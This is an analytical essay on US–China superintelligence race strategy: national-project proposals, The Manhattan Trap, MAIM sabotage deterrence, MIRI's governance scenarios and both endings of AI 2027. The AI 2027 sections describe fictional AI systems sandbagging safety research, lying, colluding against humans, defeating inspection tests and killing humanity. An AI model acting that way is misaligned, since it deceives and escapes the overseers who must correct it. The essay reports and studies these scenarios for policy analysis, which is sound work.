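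Harris and Harris also connect sabotage to theft. If an attacker destroys the secure data centre, the Americans must either stop work or move it somewhere easier to steal from. Teams studying existing buildings had told them that these probably couldn't meet the required standard. Harris and Harris therefore recommend a new data centre far from cities, with secure suppliers. They also recommend active operations against rival projects from the first day, because they don't think the project can succeed by defence alone.

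These findings are hard to check because the published report blacks out many details of the attacks and most of the witnesses are anonymous. The account of the data centre is still useful, because it comes from people who know how to attack data centres and from the man responsible for protecting one. The claim that America has no lead is much weaker. Harris and Harris themselves cite the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that American chip controls were the main limit on China's progress. If that is right, China would remain behind in important ways even if it had the same methods and models.

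Harris and Harris have doubts about whether superintelligence can be controlled, which is unusual in a report that favours winning the race. They discussed the risk with 12 current or former researchers at leading companies. Few put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence below 10%, and typical estimates ranged from 10% to 80%. Twelve people are too few to represent the field, and such a wide range mainly shows how little anyone knows. Harris and Harris still take the risk seriously. They want the project to have someone with technical expertise and real authority who would report on control directly to its leaders, legal protection for researchers who raise concerns, and the ability to halt development. They suggest building the narrowest tools that would give the United States an advantage, and delaying general superintelligence until there is good reason to think it controllable.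 They remain optimistic that researchers can solve the problem well enough.

Their view of how the project would be organised is fairly close to Aschenbrenner's. The Department of Energy would probably supervise it, but companies would run it, because few of the officials and specialists they met thought the government could manage such research from day to day. They expect the project to cost well over $300 billion a year, with much of the money coming from private investors who would share in the profits.

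They dismiss cooperation with China for now, and report that no national security professional they spoke to took the idea seriously. An agreement would need devices on the chips to reveal violations, and these are years away. But they recommend that the project help develop these devices, which would make a later agreement possible.

### The Manhattan Trap

Four months before the Gladstone report, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argued that a race to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. It accepts two assumptions of the people who want to race and asks what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

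Under those assumptions, an American project looks to China like preparation to remove its nuclear deterrent. China would have reason to attack before the project finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres that it hoped would not lead to nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid this risk, and argue that each fails:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But in that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
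- The United States might hide its progress. They think this unlikely, given how much power and equipment the project would need.
- China might refrain from attacking because it expected to win. That would require a very close race, with no time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal the project's work, it will keep up and erase the American lead, and that it will have more reason to use force if it can't. As evidence, they cite the Intelligence Rising games, in which the side that was behind sometimes attacked the leader.

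The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. AI would also have to improve extremely quickly for one country to gain such an advantage before others could respond, which would leave little time to develop ways to control each new system. Racing would reduce that time further.

The third danger remains even if the United States wins and keeps its AI under control. A company, a project director or part of the security services might command a system that could defeat every foreign army. The same system could defeat every domestic opponent, which would make a coup much easier. A race meant to protect democracy from Chinese authoritarianism might therefore end democracy in the United States.

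Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivalry is a trust dilemma. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a country in this position races only because it fears that the other will. They illustrate this with invented payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

With these numbers, the United States does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that China will do the same. (If that chance is *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*.) The threshold is this low because Katzke and Futerman value winning the race alone at only 2. If they valued it at 9, the United States would do better to hold back only if it thought China more likely than not to do so. If they valued it at 12, the United States would do better to race whatever China did, and the game would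 be a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where the argument holds and where it doesn't

The part about war is the strongest. It shows that a supporter of the project can't easily combine four popular claims: that superintelligence would make its owner invincible, that China understands this, that America will be far ahead, and that China will do nothing about it. Harris and Harris favour a project, but they provide evidence for part of this argument. Everyone they asked, from intelligence officers to energy specialists, agreed that the project would use too much electricity to hide. Harris and Harris also accept that the race could lead to war, even nuclear war, though they think mutual sabotage is more likely.

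But Katzke and Futerman's first exception treats China's awareness as fixed, when it could change. The United States might reasonably start early because it expected China to understand the stakes later, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner proposes. That would postpone the danger, and by the time China understood, it might already be far behind. A fourth exception is also possible, in which Chinese leaders understand the threat but don't attack because they are unsure how close the Americans are or fear retaliation more. The proposal known as MAIM, from March 2025, is meant to turn the threat of sabotage into a source of stability.

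According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman's argument about control doesn't support their conclusion that the probability of losing control is high. They say that they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and they show only that racing makes it more likely. A small risk can increase a good deal and still be worth taking if the alternative is bad enough.

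In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and regards that as equally bad, so it should build. It should hold back if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, or if its own chance of losing control were above 20%. Most of the range that Harris and Harris heard from researchers is above 20%. The example is tilted towards building because it treats Chinese dominance as being as bad as human extinction and leaves out war and the abuse of power at home, both of which would favour restraint.

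Anyone who built superintelligence would pose a danger of concentrating power, including a private company with no government involvement. *The Manhattan Trap* is therefore a better argument against racing than against government control. The two are easy to confuse because most plans for a government project are also plans to win the race. A government in charge of all American development would be better placed to slow it down, and the facilitators of Intelligence Rising favoured nationalisation for a similar reason. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks if the US government centralises development anyway.

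### The answer a supporter could give

A supporter of the project could reply that all three dangers already exist. American companies are trying to build superintelligence without waiting for Washington. If they came close, China would have the same reason to steal from them or attack them, and they would be easier targets than a government project. Harris and Harris say that sabotage is just as likely if development stays in private hands. On this view, the race is dangerous either way, but a government project would have better security.

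This is a good answer to people who only oppose the project, but Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that would stop all such development, private as well as public. The question is then whether governments could enforce one. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That seems optimistic. In Aschenbrenner's account, companies would run their automated researchers in the same data centres that serve customers, so an inspector might see the building and still not know what the chips were doing.

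Supporters' second reply is that restraint leaves the country exposed to a rival that cheats, while a lead gives it time and choices. This too depends on the size of the lead. A government two years ahead can pause if its researchers are worried, but China then has longer to see defeat coming and more reason to attack. A narrow lead makes an attack less tempting but a pause nearly impossible. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris identify a lead that is large enough to allow a pause and small enough not to tempt China to attack.

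A supporter could try to solve this by offering terms much earlier than Aschenbrenner suggests, while China could still punish the United States for breaking them. An agreement then would be more credible, but it would require the United States to give up some of the dominance the project was supposed to provide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. That would answer the objection that restraint depends on goodwill, but each country would still have to believe that the other saw the risks the same way.

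### US policy up to December 2026

The United States has not created a project like those Aschenbrenner and the Commission described. According to Dubach, by 21 May 2026 the leading companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition. The government also had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence, to set up such a project. Export controls on chips had loosened, though a plan to preserve a large lead would require tighter ones. Dubach treats this verdict as provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028 or later.

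The government did take more control over model releases in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

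These steps move towards a national project in one respect. Officials have shown that they can stop a company from offering a model, and early access should give them a better idea of what the companies have built. Harris and Harris complained in 2025 that Chinese intelligence might know more about OpenAI's latest work than the US government did.

But the companies still choose what to develop, pay for it and compete with one another. Early access does not by itself protect a model from theft, and the framework takes effect only when a company is preparing a release. Before then, a company could spend months using a new model for AI research inside its own data centres, which is where Harris and Harris, like Aschenbrenner, expect an intelligence explosion to begin.

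## March to May 2025: Sabotage as a deterrent

Katzke and Futerman thought China might attack an American superintelligence project, and treated this as a reason not to start one. Three months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The expectation of sabotage by rivals is meant to deter every government from seeking sole control of superintelligence.

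### Why a rival would attack

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research by themselves. If a rival began one and kept control of the result, it might gain weapons that made even a nuclear arsenal useless. If it lost control, the AI could kill people everywhere, including in countries that had nothing to do with the project. A promise of good intentions might ease other governments' fear of domination, but it would not prevent an accident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that even allies of the country running the project would have reason to worry.

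Chinese leaders would therefore have a motive to attack whether they thought superintelligence was easy or nearly impossible to control. The motive would be weaker if they expected to stay close behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that China was only about six months behind and could very likely steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja answer, much as Aschenbrenner had argued, that a recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming advantage.

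James Fearon gives another reason for doubt in the collection from Perry World House and RAND. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces, because nobody can rehearse such an attack and the defender can use decoys or disconnect systems from networks. If he is right, the loser of the race would still be too dangerous to invade. But Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might still attack.

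### The escalation ladder, and why spying helps

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. A government starts by spying on the rival project. It can move to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with training data or hackers quietly degrade a training run. It can then escalate to an open cyberattack, perhaps on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

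They also propose ways to make the threat less likely to start a war:

- Governments should explain their ladders to one another in advance and discuss which projects would provoke them.
- They should learn to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial use, so that nobody bombs a data centre that runs chatbots.
- Large data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people.
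- Rivals should allow inspections, eventually with AI tools doing some of the checking.
- Nobody should bury or fortify data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

The last of these is nearly the opposite of what Harris and Harris recommended. Under MAIM, espionage is useful to both sides. A government that can see what its rival is doing doesn't have to assume the worst, and the rival knows that it can't finish in secret. Security therefore has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for the other government to spy on the project and, if necessary, sabotage it, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. A successful programme to reach SL5 would protect American weights from China but also leave China unsure what the US was doing.

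However, a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often copy the work too. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) warns that such monitoring could become industrial espionage and raise tensions. A commenter defending MAIM on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that stealing weights might itself count as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap. That may be true, but the leading country is unlikely to see the theft as stabilizing. It will probably improve its security, which would make it harder for its rival to see what it is building.

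### Can each side see the other's progress?

Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM requires governments to strike first, before a project is complete. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says this inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and instead compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM doesn't require the victim to know who attacked, since a developer who expects sabotage has less reason to begin. This largely answers the complaint that cyberattacks are hard to trace. But covert sabotage can't serve as a warning if the victim mistakes it for a software bug.

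Arnold argues that AI progress is harder to detect than incoming missiles, which radar and satellites can pick up. Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but he considers these incomplete measures because better algorithms can matter as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. He says the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack needlessly, or might miss a new kind of model and fail to act until it was too late.

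Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. They are right about the danger, but a policy of attacking on warning makes each false alarm more harmful, so MAIM requires better intelligence than an ordinary rivalry does.

The plan also needs time. In an invented example, spies take two months to recognise a recursion, leaders take another month to decide, and each of three steps of escalation takes a month. The response takes six months in total, which is fast enough if the recursion needs a year to produce superintelligence, but not if it needs three months. A government could respond sooner by starting with missiles, but skipping the gradual steps would make war more likely.

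### Is there a clear red line?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but companies automate AI research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" because no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at recursion, when a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation without human help.

*Refining MAIM* is an April 2025 essay that David Abecassis wrote in a personal capacity for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. It objects that this line comes too late, because a country that had reached it might be very close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years, and that governments could choose earlier lines once they had better ways to monitor one another.

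They also say deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This shows that a vague threat can work, but blacking out a country is a distinct event, and a hacker who did it would know. A company whose AI systems do 70% of its research one month and 80% the next may not think it has crossed a line.

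Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the plan. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections. But without inspections, a government may not know when to carry out the threat, so the threat has less force. Hendrycks and Khoja think the process can start with ordinary espionage and develop into formal verification. This would work best if both governments began while security was still lax. Abecassis prefers to draw the line at chip factories or large concentrations of compute. These are much easier to see and disable, but controlling them would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

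### Would sabotage work?

On 13 March 2025, days after Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, three RAND researchers responded with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), in which they doubted that the threat of sabotage was credible. Mazarr later restated their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to prevent the attack.

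Hendrycks and Khoja say that leading AI projects are easy to sabotage because they depend on a few enormous data centres, which give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The two sides are partly describing different tasks. A few well-chosen attacks might stop one training run, but it would take many more to keep a determined country from starting again.

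Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually cause delay. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to one from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other and slowed each other down, but no amount of spying, hacking or bombing stopped AI development altogether. *AI 2027* also includes a sabotage campaign that fails.

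Developers could make attacks harder still by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would cost far more and take years longer to build, giving rivals time to sabotage the construction or threaten other targets. But a government might then have to attack an unfinished data centre before anyone had trained a dangerous model in it.

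Rehman and colleagues raise the further problem that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it. Suppose a government thinks sabotage has a 90% chance of succeeding. If it would lose no more from an attack than from giving up, it should continue, since it then keeps a 10% chance of winning. The two losses aren't quite equal, because a government that stays below the red line keeps its data centres and commercial AI, while a missile strike would destroy them. A covert attack that only ruins a training run would be a much weaker deterrent. Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to extend to targets outside AI, which would make it much more dangerous.

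Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend money on defences, might choose less risky research methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. These expectations are reasonable, but the effects would only slow a race that Hendrycks and colleagues had hoped to deter.

### Would it stay limited?

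A country threatening sabotage has to consider how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected that, they could ignore a Chinese threat of sabotage.

If both governments do believe the threats, they may become too quick to act. Arnold describes how each side, expecting an attack as it nears superintelligence, could attack first. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates these dangers. They argue that a country trying to dominate all the others is the aggressor, and that its rivals' sabotage is self-defence. They acknowledge that most people don't yet see building superintelligence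 as a grave provocation, but expect this to change as governments come to understand the stakes.

If governments would attack even without a doctrine of sabotage, an agreed escalation ladder could prevent some mistakes. If they wouldn't, the doctrine gives them a reason to prepare attacks they might not otherwise have considered. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. Some months later, Mazarr reported that neither government seemed to expect a sudden and decisive defeat in AI.

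Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, in which the two governments would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other technically, and disperse or fortify their infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Such fortification would be alarming under MAIM, but Mazarr can welcome it because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, none of which lets one country dominate. If he is wrong, the two countries could race to superintelligence with no means of stopping each other.

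### MIRI's four worlds

In May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared MAIM with three other possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The team rated each future for four dangers, including "lock-in", in which harmful values or institutions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

| World | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
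| Light-Touch: companies lead, with little government control | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project: the government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage: rivals hold each other back, as in MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt: countries agree to stop dangerous development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The Light-Touch world is closest to conditions in 2025. It alarms China less than a military project would, but companies race each other and can't protect their models from foreign states. The team doesn't expect this arrangement to last, because governments will want more control once private companies can build systems that help design new weapons. The team also doubts that better defensive technology would make widespread access to AI safe, as some people hope, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than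 to defend against.

A national project has a low misuse rating because it could restrict access to dangerous models. To succeed, however, it would have to keep its lead, prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, avoid war, have enough compute, keep its AI under control, turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage, and not abuse the resulting power. If it had a 90% chance of doing each of these seven things, and the chances were independent (both invented assumptions), it would have only a 48% chance of doing them all.

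The Threat of Sabotage carries a lower risk of loss of control because it slows development. It remains stable only while each government can detect and stop a dangerous project before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. Even if the United States and China no longer feared domination by each other, both could rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

The team wants the world to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and then use it for a halt that might last decades. Since there isn't yet enough political support for a halt, the team mainly asks governments to build the off switch. People who doubt that AI will escape human control might still want one, for use against terrorism or in a crisis between states.

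The team finds the other three worlds unacceptable largely because it thinks building superintelligence soon would, by default, lead to loss of control. It thinks the necessary safety research could take decades, and that only an enforced halt reliably provides that much time. Someone who thought superintelligence would probably be controllable would see less difference between the worlds, though the high risk of war would still count against a national project and the Threat of Sabotage.

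The four ratings also favour a halt because the team rated one that works. The team lists "difficult to implement" among a halt's drawbacks, but this doesn't affect the ratings. If one government signed a halt agreement and secretly continued, the danger could be closer to that of a national project. A fairer comparison would include each strategy's chance of success.

MIRI's team and the supporters of MAIM agree more about enforcement than their preferred outcomes suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations, and they see deterrence as a way to reach such a halt. The MIRI team thinks a sabotage regime could become more stable if countries allowed more monitoring and dismantled some data centres, much as naval powers scrapped ships under the Washington treaty of 1922. It would then closely resemble an off switch. *AI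 2040* later included a related threat, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, in its plan for a verified agreement.

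## April 2025: AI 2027, a stolen model and two endings

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, describes a race in which the United States and China both try sabotage and neither stops the other. A month earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed using the threat of sabotage to hold back a race to superintelligence. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worked with Eli Lifland, a highly ranked competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

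The AI 2027 team began with the present day and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again several times. AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are about advanced AI. After publication, they kept running the exercises and invited people who work on AI policy to take part.

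The team wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible continuation. They then went back to the same decision and wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast. They recommend neither, though they think slowing down is the better choice, and *AI 2040* later described what they would do. They also expected real events to take longer than the story. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

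### From six months behind to two

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, including older and smuggled chips, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader has long distrusted software companies but now decides to catch up. He starts merging the country's AI research under DeepCent and sends more than 80% of new AI chips to a guarded site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

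Spies already pass OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets to China. Chinese leaders want the model weights too, but they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain would notice the theft and improve its security. They could steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to reach it. They wait until February 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the company's rate of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's security, at about SL3, is too weak to keep out a leading state. With help from inside the company, Chinese operatives copy Agent-2's weights, and OpenBrain notices too late to stop them.

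Shortly before the theft, the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and settles for stricter security terms in its defence contract. After the theft, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. These do no serious immediate damage, because 40% of China's AI compute is now at Tianwan, cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

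Hendrycks and Khoja thought concentrated data centres would be easy to sabotage. In *AI 2027*, gathering the chips in one place makes them easier to defend against hackers but a better target for missiles. By August, the White House has asked the Pentagon to plan such strikes.

Meanwhile, OpenBrain's progress multiplier rises quickly:

| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
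| Early 2026 | 1.5, with Agent-1 | About six months behind by the middle of the year |
| January 2027 | 3, with Agent-2 | Steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | 4, with Agent-3 | Working to run Agent-2 efficiently |
| June 2027 | 10, with Agent-3 | |
| August 2027 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | 50, with Agent-4 | Still two months behind |

By August DeepCent has trained its stolen copy further, but it progresses only half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has fewer chips. China has 10% of the world's AI compute, while American companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%. China stays close because DeepCent uses almost all of the country's compute, while competing American companies split theirs.

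### What a two-month lead is worth

At a multiplier of 25, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress every month, while DeepCent, at 10, makes 10 months' worth. DeepCent's two-month lag is therefore equivalent to 20 months of ordinary progress. If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent would catch up in at most two months, and sooner if its AIs got better at research in the meantime.

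The longer OpenBrain races, the longer it could later pause without losing its lead. If both companies continued at those speeds for another month, the gap would grow from 20 months of ordinary progress to 35, and DeepCent would need three and a half months to close it. Each extra month of racing would therefore allow another month and a half of pause. Waiting would also increase the danger, because OpenBrain spends the next month introducing Agent-4, which is misaligned and soon does most of the research.

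The lead grows more slowly in the story than in this calculation, presumably because DeepCent's multiplier rises too. In October DeepCent is still two months behind. But the gap in ability can grow even if the lead stays the same length. Two months equal 20 months of ordinary progress at a multiplier of 10, and 50 months at a multiplier of 25. The *AI 2027* team similarly told critics that a lead of a few months becomes a big gap in capability during an intelligence explosion.

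OpenBrain could also slow down without stopping. In September its safety team proposes shelving Agent-4 and having Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. Agent-3 had given OpenBrain a multiplier of 25 in August, so on that month's figures OpenBrain would still be moving faster than DeepCent. The assumption of the proposal's opponents that any slowdown would sacrifice the lead therefore seems too strong. The greater setback would come from replacing Agent-4 with a weaker model, because OpenBrain would have to regain abilities it already had.

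### How the theft affects the decision in October

The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but circumstantial. The model seems to be deliberately doing some safety research badly, and tools for examining its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is angry, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives.

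Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that nobody has proved it misaligned, and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The United States could slow down and stay ahead only by sabotaging DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

*AI 2027* has no version without the theft, but the slowdown ending allows a rough comparison. In that ending, OpenBrain decides to slow down in October 2027 and has an aligned model about three months later, in January 2028. The six-month lead it had in 2026 would have been long enough for this work, but the lead has shrunk to two months, and by December OpenBrain and DeepCent have models of similar ability. Without the theft, the lead might have grown to more than six months, because DeepCent would have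 had only its own weaker models to help with research. But a spy was still passing on algorithmic secrets for part of 2027, so China would have kept up to some extent anyway.

The theft also strengthens the view in Washington that AI is an arms race, which makes it harder for the safety team to win support for a pause, whatever the size of the US lead. Still, in one ending the committee votes to slow down even though the US leads by only two months.

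### Why China steals only one model

*AI 2027* gives practical reasons why model weights are stolen only once. After February, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fastest outside connections. Agent-3 is such a large file that another theft like the first would take more than three months. China could mount a bigger operation, but American intelligence agencies, now on high alert, are confident they would have advance warning.

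The time limit matters because DeepCent is two months behind. After three months, it should already have passed the model it set out to steal. Another theft would be worth the risk only if it were much faster or DeepCent had fallen further behind.

This argument is strongest if the valuable model is a very large file and a thief has to take all of it. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model distilled from Agent-3. DeepCent could buy access and try distillation too, but in the scenario it never does. If distillation worked well, China could narrow the gap without a second break-in, and a pause by OpenBrain would be even riskier than the scenario suggests.

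### The race ending

After the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader believes the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. Most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

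Aschenbrenner expected the United States to offer China terms once victory was certain, but in this ending China makes the offer and the United States refuses. China is willing to concede the most when it is furthest behind, but American leaders then see the least reason to accept. They also misjudge what winning would mean, because by then they no longer control the AI they are relying on to win.

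In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same case to Beijing about America. Both governments respond by giving their AIs control of new factories and a larger role in the armed forces. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned and recognises what Agent-5 is doing. The two AIs want different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

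In 2029 the governments agree to end the arms build-up. The two countries' AIs propose a new system, Consensus-1, to replace them both, and say it will be built to help America and China flourish. They design it together to serve their own goals instead, and the countries install it under international monitoring. Consensus-1 waits until humans can no longer resist, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

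### The slowdown ending

In this version the committee restricts communication between copies of Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, increasing OpenBrain's expertise fivefold. They catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and shut it down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can see when it is plotting. Its multiplier is only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

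OpenBrain has now used up its lead, so the President gives it an advantage in compute instead. Under the Defense Production Act, he shuts down the advanced AI projects of its five closest American competitors and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The competitors' leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's.

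Sabotage works somewhat better than it did in February 2027. American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25%, and later by 40%, but never stop it. In February 2028 OpenBrain is making algorithmic progress at 200 times the ordinary rate and DeepCent at 150 times. The ratio between them is smaller than in August 2027, when the multipliers were 25 and 10, but OpenBrain's lead still grows by 50 months of ordinary progress every month.

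China wants both countries to slow down and considers going to war if America refuses. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think technical checks on compliance might work, but neither government is convinced or wants to appear to give in, so they do nothing. Two months later the American AI offers the President restraint, a race for total victory or a deal, and he chooses the race.

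DeepCent has meanwhile adopted a quick alignment method that does not work. At a summit in June 2028, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China lets them examine the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick. They agree to run American-designed tests on their own computers, but DeepCent-2 has long been in charge of security there, and the tests find nothing wrong.

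In July DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, the American superintelligence, and offers to betray China for a share of the resources in space. Safer-4 agrees and reports the whole conversation to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty, which the AIs have designed to hide their real agreement. Around 2030, AI systems help protesters overthrow the Chinese government, and most countries join a world government that the United States controls.

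### Treaties that only the AIs can check

In both endings the AIs design the treaty that lasts. In the slowdown ending, which gives more detail, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only the approved AI. They do this at the same pace so that neither gains by breaking the agreement halfway. Once most of the chips are in place, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own AI-controlled forces.

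An AI-designed system is a plausible answer to the problem of trust between governments, but it requires each government to trust the AI that designed it. In the slowdown ending, the Americans can safely do this because their AI is aligned. The Chinese government is deceived in both endings, and the American government is also deceived in the race ending. The technical method is much the same in both. An earlier agreement would have needed less sophisticated verification, which people could still have checked themselves.

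The American victory in the slowdown ending depends on China's AI being misaligned. DeepCent-2 betrays China because it doesn't care what happens to the country. If DeepCent had also aligned its model, Safer-4 would have had to bargain with an AI loyal to Beijing. OpenBrain would still have had more compute, but China would probably have kept its government and a larger share of whatever the two countries divided.

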